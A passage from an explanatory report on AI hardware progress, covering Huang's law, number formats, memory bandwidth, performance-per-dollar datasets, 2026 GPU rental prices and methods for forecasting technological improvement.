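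The claim of a 25-fold gain in five years clearly fails for a fixed number format, where a doubling every 2.3 years gives a 4.5-fold gain. Epoch AI compared Huang's law with the performance per dollar of 470 graphics chips and called the law "strongly overstated". But it used 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the tensor cores that AI developers wanted. The table shows that 25-fold in five years does match Nvidia's record if the comparison starts with 32-bit numbers and ends with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Huang's original statement was also about how fast one kind of program ran, which depends partly on software, so data on chips can't refute it.

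Later versions of the claim were about AI. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal, citing Dally, reported a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020. That figure is the A100's 8-bit speed with sparsity divided by the K20X's 32-bit speed. The newspaper defined Huang's law as performance more than doubling every two years, a much weaker claim than a 25-fold gain in five years.

The weaker claim can be tested by comparing chips in the same number format. The V100 of 2017 did about 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its tensor cores, and the Blackwell Ultra of August 2025 does 2,500 trillion. That is a 21-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 1.9 years, slightly faster than the two-year version of Moore's law. At that rate, speed grows about 6-fold in five years.

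The technology journalist Joel Hruska argued in 2020 that Huang's law did not exist, because the gains depended on Moore's law and manufacturers had been picking "low-hanging fruit" that would run out. The Chip Letter replied that the gains depended only partly on Moore's law and had by then lasted eleven years, but agreed that some of them could not be repeated. It proposed a weak form of the law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate. The data since 2017 fit this weak form well.

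### Which gains can continue

Shorter number formats were the largest factor in Dally's account, but they can't get much shorter. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before each number is a single bit. On the H100, halving the format from 16 to 8 bits doubles the rated speed. If that continued, the last two halvings would quadruple the rated speed, but very few networks are likely to tolerate one-bit numbers. A 4-bit integer already has rounding errors of up to 33%. Dally showed that spacing the 16 possible values logarithmically cuts the worst error to 9%, and that giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor helps further. To keep a model accurate, developers often need more precise numbers for training than for running the finished network.

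Most of the gain from bigger instructions has already been made. Overhead is down to 16% of the energy, so removing all of it would make the chip only 19% more efficient.

Dally nevertheless expects about another tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement. *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, reports that he is confident Huang's law will continue. An Nvidia test chip reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion 8-bit ones for the H100. But the test chip measures only 0.153 square millimetres, and it reached that figure at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly, on inputs that were half zeros. A full-size chip would probably gain much less.

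Lithography machines can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, which limits the size of a die, a single piece of silicon. The H100's die already covers 814 square millimetres. In the Blackwell generation, Nvidia got around this limit by joining two dies, each close to the maximum size, into one GPU. The second die doubles the GPU's speed but also its transistor count.

Much of the recent progress came from putting two dies in one chip. At 16 bits, the H100 does 990 trillion operations per second, and the Blackwell Ultra does 1,250 trillion on each of its two dies, a gain per die of 26% in three years, or about 8% a year. Blackwell and the H100 use closely related manufacturing processes, so a new process may bring a larger gain. Other companies are not far ahead. Amazon's Trainium2 of December 2024 does 670 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI lists Huawei's Ascend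 920 of October 2025 at 900 trillion, both less than the H100.

Chip power can keep rising for some time because data centres can install liquid cooling, but not at the old rate for ever. If power stays fixed, a chip can only get faster by becoming more efficient. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that efficiency rose 40% a year among the most efficient chips. At that rate, with power fixed, speed would grow 5.4-fold in five years. Matching Huang's 25-fold increase would also take 4.6 times as much power.

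### The lag of memory bandwidth

An AI chip stores a network's weights in separate memory chips beside the processor, which must read them before it can multiply. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, doubled only every 4.1 years. Over ten years at these rates, 32-bit arithmetic would become 20 times faster and memory bandwidth would grow 5.4 times. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) covers a longer period and finds a wider gap. Over 20 years, peak computing speed rose 60,000-fold (doubling every 1.3 years), memory bandwidth 100-fold (every 3.0 years) and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold (every 4.1 years). The computing figure probably includes gains from the change of number formats, because its doubling time is so short.

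The K20X could do about 63 operations in the time it took to read one 32-bit number from memory. The H100 can do about 580 for each 16-bit number and the Blackwell chip about 625. This gap between computing and memory speed matters a great deal when a language model writes text for one user, because the chip has to read every weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying large matrices avoids the problem because the chip uses each number many times after reading it once.

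A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3.4 terabytes per second from memory, and it has to read all the weights to produce each token, so it can produce at most about 49 tokens per second for one user. Its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 tokens per second. Companies close part of this gap by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight several times for each read. Shorter number formats also help, because 4-bit weights take up half as much memory as 8-bit ones.

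From the A100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Some designers trade memory capacity for more speed. Groq keeps weights in on-chip memory, which its chip can read at about 80 terabytes per second, but each chip holds only a few hundred megabytes. At 500 megabytes per chip, the 70-gigabyte model would need 140 chips. Nvidia has since added this approach to its own products. At Hot Chips 2026, NVIDIA (2026) presented its new Rubin GPU alongside the Groq 3 LPX, which it sells for generating tokens quickly.

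### Specialised chips and the computers they leave behind

Most programs don't consist of matrix multiplications, so they gain little from these advances. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that the move to specialised chips could also slow the improvement of ordinary processors. They write that computing improved in a cycle for decades. The first computers were expensive and served a few valuable uses, such as military and space projects. Sales paid for better and cheaper chips, which attracted new industries, and their purchases paid for the next improvement.

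Specialised chips can reverse this cycle. When the buyers with the most to gain switch to them, fewer customers are left to pay for better general-purpose processors. Those processors then improve more slowly, which gives more buyers a reason to switch. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, this self-reinforcing process will keep splitting computing into separate fields that benefit each other less. In a later article with the same title, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) describe a "fast lane" of applications with powerful specialised processors and a "slow lane" of those stuck with general-purpose ones.

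Specialised chips became more attractive as growth in the single-thread performance of ordinary processors slowed. Suppose a specialised chip starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary processor. Until 2003, ordinary processors improved by 52% a year, fast enough to catch up in five and a half years, often before sales of the specialised chip had covered its design cost. At the 3.5% a year of 2015 to 2018, catching up would take 67 years. Programs that can use many cores improved faster than that, so the specialised chip's lead would be shorter for them.

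There is good evidence that slower progress in processors pushes buyers towards specialised chips, but it is harder to show the rest of the argument, that losing those buyers slows progress further. Clock speeds stalled in 2004 because of heat, long before AI chips sold in large numbers, so lost demand did not cause the original slowdown. Ordinary processors are also made in the same foundries as AI chips, and AI companies' spending at TSMC helps pay for nodes that processor makers use too. Nvidia's chips are less specialised than the argument suggests, since they also run physical simulations and other parallel programs. Slower progress is a problem mainly for programs that have to run one step at a time, and it has affected them since clock speeds stopped rising.

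## Performance per dollar: what the data show

AI chips have become more expensive, but their speed has risen by more than their price. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose 14.8% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling about every five years. Estimates of the growth in graphics chips' performance per dollar range from about 15% to about 50% a year.

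### Seventy years of computing per dollar

In 2001 the economist William Nordhaus published a series on the cost of computing that covered a century and a half. He measured computing power in millions of "standard operations" per second, a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications, and adjusted the dollars for consumer prices. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee built a similar series in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended to 2014. The research group AI Impacts compared these and other series in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). The growth rates below are calculated from the number of years a tenfold gain took.

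| Series | Measure per dollar | Years for a tenfold gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, since 1940 | Standard operations per second | 5.3 | 55% |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 1940–2014 | MIPS | 5.2 | 56% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | MIPS | 5.6 | 51% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | FLOP/s | 7.7 | 35% |

The first two rows both draw heavily on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec collected, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a separate dataset and found nearly the same rate for MIPS, but a much slower one for FLOP/s.

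These averages combine periods of very different growth. Nordhaus found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year from 1980. At 30% a year, performance per dollar grows 190-fold in twenty years, and at 80% it grows about 127,000-fold. A forecast made in 1980 that extended the 1970s rate to 2000 would have been too low by a factor of more than 600.

Muehlhauser and Rieber's data show performance per dollar growing tenfold about every four years from 2000 to 2014, or about 78% a year. But the data appear to cover only ordinary processors, and AI Impacts noticed that the series seemed to fall sharply in its last few years.

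### The slower rate that AI Impacts found in 2017

AI Impacts then looked at the most recent years separately in *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), using the peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices of Nvidia and AMD graphics chips and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, mostly from Wikipedia. Performance per dollar for the cheapest computing was rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26% a year, compared with tenfold every four years over the previous quarter of a century. A decade at the new rate gives a 4- to 10-fold gain, compared with 316-fold at the old rate.

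A second dataset supported the same conclusion. The benchmarking site Passmark publishes test scores and prices for graphics chips. AI Impacts collected old versions of its list of the 50 best-value chips and tracked the 95th percentile, because the top entries looked like errors. Test score per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, a rate of tenfold every 12 years.

The slowdown was probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The four-year figure came mostly from instructions per second on ordinary processors, while the 2017 figure measured arithmetic on graphics chips. For FLOP/s, growth fell from Sandberg and Bostrom's long-run rate of 35% a year to between 15% and 26%. AI Impacts also found no sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017, so any break in the trend must have come earlier.

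The 32-bit measure also left out the gains that mattered most to AI developers at the time. Asya Bergal estimated in 2019 that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years (17% a year) for 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and every 1.8 years (47% a year) for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI suspects that these estimates rest on only nine data points, too few to make any of them reliable.

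### Epoch AI's 470 graphics chips

In a 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets and removed duplicates, which left 470 graphics chips that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released from 2006 to 2021. It fitted an exponential trend to 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar for the whole set and for two smaller groups.

| Chips | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 | 33% |
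| Used in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 | 26% |

The rates differ partly because the mix of chips in a group can change over time. The older chips in the machine learning group were average value for money, while the recent ones were among the best available. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories spent more over the years and moved to better chips. The group's trend line includes both that move and the improvement of the chips themselves. At the rates in the table, machine learning chips gained about 5% a year on the typical chip, or 1.7-fold in ten years. A move from average chips to ones 1.7 times as good would explain the whole difference. Chance could also explain it, since the interval for the 26 chips includes 2.46 years.

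Chance is a less likely explanation for the slow growth of the best-value chips, because that difference is statistically significant. The fitted rates imply that the best chip's lead over the typical one halved in 15 years.

Epoch AI concluded that the most reliable estimate of the doubling time for performance per dollar was about 2.5 years, and that anything below two years or above three was implausible. Its later estimate for AI chips is 1.7 years.

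### What buyers got for each dollar from 2023 to 2025

The 1.7-year figure measures something different. Instead of giving each chip one point at its release, Epoch AI estimated how much computing buyers got in each quarter for everything they spent on AI chips:

performance per dollar = sum of (rating × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

A chip's rating is its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is about 15,840 trillion. The calculation covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, with prices in 2025 dollars. Each chip counts in proportion to how much buyers spent on it, so Nvidia dominates the result.

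The table shows quarterly averages recalculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip. A value of 1 equals the H100's performance per dollar at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | H100/H200 share of spending | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 48% | – |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | 63% | – |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 70% | – |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 86% | – |
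| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 72% | – |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 70% | – |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 71% | – |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 51% | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 21% | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 14% | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 7% | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.33 | 1% | 79% |

Performance per dollar grew 49% a year on an exponential trend fitted to all twelve quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to the H100, whose price hardly changed. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. In the last quarter of 2025, with the switch nearly complete, it rose by 2%.

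The average rate of improvement in performance per dollar depends heavily on when the measurement starts and stops. A forecaster who fitted a line in mid-2024 would likely have found a different rate from one who used only the quarters after that, or one who waited for the whole series.

| Quarters in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 to 2024 Q2 | 6% | 12 years | 1.3 times |
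| 2024 Q3 to 2025 Q4 | 97% | 1 year | 30 times |
| All twelve | 49% | 1.7 years | 7.3 times |

A forecaster extrapolating from sales in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress in performance per dollar had almost stopped and that a tenfold gain would take about 40 years. That trend line gives a value of about 1.06 for the end of 2025, less than half the actual 2.33. Nvidia had already announced Blackwell in March 2024, so a forecaster who also looked at product announcements would have expected a jump.

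Epoch AI calculated the interval of 36% to 66% by refitting the line to random resamples of the twelve quarters, so it reflects how much those quarters scatter around the line and doesn't account for this kind of mistake. The interval is probably too narrow, because neighbouring quarters consist largely of the same chips and so aren't independent. The twelve quarters also include only one full change of chip generation.

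A longer comparison gives some support for the 49% figure. According to Epoch AI, the Blackwell Ultra chip in Nvidia's GB300 module costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high after nine years, which is also an increase of 49% a year.

### How each choice moves the answer

Epoch AI has published several estimates of how fast AI chips' performance per dollar improves. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave the lowest. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's dashboard gave 37% a year, and the 5 November 2026 edition, *Trends in AI*, gives 49%. The increase from 30% to 49% is not good evidence that progress sped up, because the method also changed.

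The older method, which Epoch AI describes on a separate page, counts chips by release date and includes the server around them. It divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. When chip prices are rising, including the server usually raises the measured growth rate of performance per dollar. If a chip's price triples from $10,000 to $30,000 while its share of the rest of the server stays at $10,000, the total price per chip only doubles, from $20,000 to $40,000.

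A new chip enters a release-date series at once, even if almost nobody can buy it, but affects a sales-weighted series only when buyers spend heavily on it. Release dates are therefore better for studying what engineers can make, and sales weights for studying how much computing AI companies are getting for their budgets.

Chip prices are uncertain because Nvidia typically publishes no official price for its top data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate bulk deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their 102 GPUs out of the price analysis. Epoch AI fills the prices in its hardware database from news coverage and price archives. For its sales-weighted measure, it estimates what buyers actually paid, putting the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Together with inflation, those cuts made the H100 25% better value in three years with no change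 in its speed. Epoch AI uses the same price in every quarter for most other chips, so the measure misses later discounts and price rises.

The makers' profit margins distort comparisons between chips. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses the selling price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for them it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 in the table above, while Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra scores 2.3. Customers who rent a TPU also pay Google's margin. The effect on the average is modest because the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together made up only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

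The choice of number format can change the growth rate by ten percentage points or more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar grew 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 41% for 16-bit, or 40% and 50% if every program could use sparsity. Epoch AI's older data gave 30% for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI tracked tensor cores separately from the earlier, ordinary circuits, while Del Sozzo and colleagues treat them as a continuation of those circuits. Their approach describes what Nvidia's customers gained, but it makes the one-time jump from adding tensor cores part of a yearly trend. They doubt that the trends will continue at these rates.

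Epoch AI's bit-based rating mostly avoids this problem. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the rating stays the same. The Blackwell Ultra is an exception, since its 4-bit speed is about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed. Epoch AI rates it at 200 times the P100, which did 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That implies a rating of about 60,000 trillion for the Blackwell Ultra. Its 16-bit speed of 2,500 trillion operations per second would give a rating of only 40,000 trillion, so Epoch AI appears to have used the 4-bit speed. With the lower rating, the chip would be slightly worse value than the first Blackwell, and the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 would fall from 49% to about 40%.

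All of these datasets use peak speed, which is the wrong measure for programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year. Over ten years, that is a twofold gain, compared with about 31-fold for 16-bit arithmetic. Real performance can also grow faster than peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through many steps by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

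Adjusting for inflation matters less, raising Epoch AI's figure from 45% to 49%. Del Sozzo and colleagues use current dollars, so their 41% for 16-bit arithmetic is more comparable to Epoch AI's 45%. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* adjusts with the US consumer price index, which reflects what else buyers could have bought with the money. The older Epoch AI method used a producer price index for the data industry. An index of chip prices would cancel much of the measured gain, because it falls when chips improve.

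### Price, cost and the price of an AI answer

Like the indexes of processor prices, these datasets track prices rather than manufacturing costs. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. Its successor is twice as fast, costs $15,000 to make and, because a competitor has appeared, sells for $30,000. Performance per dollar of price has risen 2.7-fold, but performance per dollar of manufacturing cost has risen only 1.3-fold. The remaining factor of two came from a lower markup, which can't keep falling indefinitely. During a shortage, the price can rise while the manufacturing cost stays the same, so performance per dollar falls even though the technology hasn't got worse.

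The price of the same level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of computing. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests of language models fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold reduction a year to better algorithms and use Rahman's figure of 30% a year for hardware. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about 11 to 16% of the decline. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and produced much more text for each answer.

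### Chip and rental prices in the shortage of 2026

In 2026 AI companies wanted more chips than manufacturers could supply, and prices rose even for old models. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 graphics card cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, but its price rose to $13,250 and then $16,000 in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. At $16,000, the card offered 46% less performance per dollar than at launch.

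Part of this increase came from higher costs, because memory makers had moved production to the specialised memory that AI servers use, which left less for everything else. The research firm TrendForce expected supplies to stay tight through 2027. The rest of the increase reflects what buyers were willing to pay. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series ends in 2025, so it includes none of these increases.

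Rental prices show the shortage more directly, because customers pay by the hour for the chips available that day. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that the market-data firm Silicon Data put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August, while the B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that by 7 September the trading platform Ornn had the H100 at $3.28, up 22% in a month, and the B200 at $6.75.

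The next table converts these rents into billions of billions of operations at peak speed. The assumed peak speeds are 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100 and 2,250 trillion for the B200, which is slightly slower than the Blackwell chip in the GB200 module.

| Date (source of the rent) | H100, operations per dollar | B200, operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 (Silicon Data) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
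| August 2026 (Silicon Data) | 1.2 | 1.4–1.5 |
| 7 September 2026 (Ornn) | 1.1 | 1.2 |

A dollar therefore bought less rented computing as the year went on. By Silicon Data's figures, it bought about a third less on the H100 in August than in January, and 9 to 14% less on the B200. The Ornn figures come from a different sample, so the further drop in September is less certain.

Customers were paying for more than peak arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and on 7 September it rented for $4.56, 39% more than the H100. In January the older H100 also gave more operations per dollar than the B200.

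The increase was uneven. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 and B200 rents fell to a first-quarter low about 23% below their January level, then recovered in April and May. At that low, a dollar rented about 30% more time on these chips than in January.

Reports also differ on the size of the later rise in rents. That article gives increases since January of 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200, citing Ornn data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% and 160%, citing the same firm, and presents the 143% as the gap between rents and a schedule in which a chip loses its value evenly over six years. In both articles, rents rose for every model in the data.

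Advertised rents differ from the ones customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of transaction prices was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Customers with fixed-price contracts from earlier years paid less than the current market rate, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, but their providers could raise prices when those contracts ended. Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* cites Bloomberg as saying that companies make the great majority of computing deals privately. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy began publishing daily reference prices for four Nvidia chips, per hour and per million output tokens.

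Rents can rise this much even when costs don't, because they were already well above the cost of the chip. A $26,000 H100 costs about 50 cents an hour if used continuously for six years, or about a dollar an hour if used for three. The rent also has to cover the rest of the server, the building, electricity, financing and hours when nobody rents the chip. But most of those costs don't go up when customers compete for the same chips, so much of an increase goes to the provider. The cloud company Nebius, for example, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17 to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

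Late in the year SpaceX, a large provider that rents out chips from its AI data centres, lowered its rates for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. It also offered H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with an Ornn transaction price of $6.53. Even after the cut, its Blackwell rates were at least twice what Silicon Data had recorded for the B200 in January.

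## Methods for projecting the rate of improvement

Forecasting from a past growth rate requires an assumption about how the rate will behave in future. The US Air Force was among the first organisations to make such forecasts systematically. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Air Force generals began plotting technical trends and extending them in the early 1950s because new aircraft took decades to design, approve and deliver. Forecasters now use five main procedures.

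| Procedure | Formula | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly rate | cost = *a* × e^(−*rt*) | past costs |
| Wright's law | cost = *a* × *x*^(−*w*) | past costs and production, and a forecast of production |
| S-curve | performance = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *τ*))) | past performance and the ceiling *K* |
| Physical limit | years left = doubling time × log₂(limit / present level) | the limit, the present level and a rate |
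| Rising rate | ln(performance) = *a* + e^(*b* + *ct*) | a very long series |

Here *t* is time in years and *x* is the number of units ever made. The other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates from data.

### A constant rate, or one that depends on production

Extrapolating a constant rate of improvement requires less information than other projection methods. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) recommends using only record-breaking products and following a whole technology instead of one company or product generation. It also argues that short stretches of a noisy exponential often look like S-curves, but that the resemblance doesn't last.

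Wright's law predicts cost from experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that labour costs fell as workers gained practice and got better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he studied a fixed design. Later users of the law also apply it to products whose design keeps changing.

If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. When total production grows 40% a year, the cost therefore falls about 10% a year. If total production starts doubling every year, the cost falls 20% a year, but a constant-rate forecast still predicts 10%. The two methods' forecasts therefore differ most when demand suddenly booms or collapses.

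### Ceilings and physical limits

Forecasters who expect a slowdown often fit an S-curve, as Burg and Ausubel did for Intel's chips. The ceiling is hard to estimate early enough to be useful. On an S-curve the growth rate is *r* × (1 − performance / *K*), where *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate far below it. If *r* is 0.35, performance doubles about every 2.0 years at 1% of the ceiling and every 2.2 years at 10%. Almost seven years pass between those two points, and noise in the data can easily hide so small a change.

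A technology can also reach its limit without ending the wider trend, as the investor Steve Jurvetson wrote of computing in *transcending moores law* (2009). A forecaster who accepts this still has to guess whether a new technology will arrive in time to continue the trend.

A forecaster can take the ceiling from physics instead of estimating it from the data. An 8-bit addition that erases ten bits could become about a million times more efficient, or 20 doublings, before reaching Landauer's limit. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a reliable circuit would realistically need at least 100 times the thermal energy *kT* per erased bit, about 140 times Landauer's limit, which would leave 13 doublings. If efficiency kept improving by the 40% a year that Rahman found for leading AI chips,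 it would reach the first limit after 41 years and the second after 26.

These dates also assume that efficiency improves at a constant rate until it reaches the limit. Growth at that rate cannot continue past them, but it could stop sooner. Clock speeds, for example, stalled while circuits still used far more energy than Landauer's limit requires.

### Growth whose rate itself rises

Other forecasters think a constant rate is too pessimistic. Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, wrote in *What Next?* (1999) that exponential growth could not go on forever, but that for a century the industry had overcome each barrier with new inventions, and progress seemed to be accelerating.

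Ray Kurzweil offered a mathematical reason for acceleration in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed that computing speed per dollar, *V*, is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, *W*, and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to *V*. Knowledge then grows exponentially at a constant rate. He next multiplied the arrival of knowledge by the resources spent on computing, *N*, which also grow exponentially:

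d*W*/d*t* = *c* × *N* × *W*

The growth rate of *W* is now *c* × *N*, so it rises as fast as spending does. Performance therefore grows double-exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

The conclusion depends heavily on the last *W* in that equation, which means that doubling knowledge doubles the pace of discovery and that discoveries don't tend to get harder. If the pace rose only with the square root of *W*, the same growth in spending would eventually make knowledge grow at a constant rate. That rate would be 44% a year if spending grew 20% a year.

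Kurzweil fitted this curve to twentieth-century computers:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time implied by the formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023. Kurzweil predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's computing capacity.

The LessWrong post argued that this trend was still intact in 2023, and that published doubling times of two to three years were too slow because they captured only the flattening S-curve of graphics chips. Performance per dollar would improve roughly 1,000-fold by 2030 on the accelerating trend and 10-fold on a constant one. But the best chip in the post's own price table, Nvidia's H100, provided 1.3 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second for $1,000, about 80 times less than Kurzweil's figure. A commenter pointed out that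 the RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, did better on its tensor cores. It provides 4.1 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000, or 8.3 × 10^14 with sparsity, which is still 12 to 24 times less than Kurzweil's figure.

Another commenter used Wikipedia's price data to measure how long each 100-fold gain in performance per dollar had taken. The gain starting in 1997 took six years, the one starting in 2003 took nine, and the one starting in 2012 took eleven. Annual growth therefore fell from 115% to 67% and then to 52%. In Epoch AI's sales-weighted series, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, while Kurzweil's formula gives more than 8-fold for the same period.

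The evidence for acceleration before 2000 is better. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six long series on storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which began in the nineteenth century. A rising rate of improvement fitted all six significantly better than a constant one. But three kinds of curve fitted almost equally well: a double exponential, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and two constant rates with a single break between them. The curve with one break scored best on five of the six series, but the margin was too small to show which kind is right.

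These curves fit the same past data but give very different forecasts. If the data contain a single break, perhaps the change from mechanical to electronic machines, the right forecast extends the later rate without further acceleration. The 2011 paper also warns that if one break is allowed, there is no reason to rule out another.

### How the rules performed on past data

Hindcasting is the fairest way to compare forecasting rules. A researcher picks a past year, fits each rule to the data available then, and checks its forecasts against what followed. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested rules this way on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of cost data for each.

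The six rules tested were a constant rate of improvement, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, Goddard's rule, and two combinations of these ideas. Under Goddard's rule, cost depends on the current year's production. One combination used total and yearly production, and the other, from the economist William Nordhaus, used total production and time.

Wright's law forecast most accurately, with the constant-rate rule close behind. Goddard's rule did worst over short periods, and the rule with both production measures did worst over long ones, probably because its extra parameter made it fit noise in the data. Nordhaus's rule fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the ranking.

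The two methods nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry in the sample. If total production grows at a logarithmic rate *g* and cost falls at a rate *r*, Wright's law holds automatically with *w* = *r*/*g*. Such data therefore can't be used to tell whether experience or the passage of time lowers costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

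The advantage of Wright's law would probably be smaller in practice, because Nagy and colleagues tested it using known production levels, which a forecaster would also have to predict. Errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules.

### How large the errors should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned the constant rate into a forecast with error bars. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. Shocks persist, so a bad year moves every later forecast. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *m* the number of past yearly changes and *T* the number of years ahead, then

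expected squared error ≈ *K*² × (*T* + *T*²/*m*)

The first term in the forecast error comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, and even a small mistake has a larger effect with each year of the forecast. The terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from six years of data. The errors grew with *T* as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, because years of faster or slower progress tended to come in runs. A corrected formula allows for this. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

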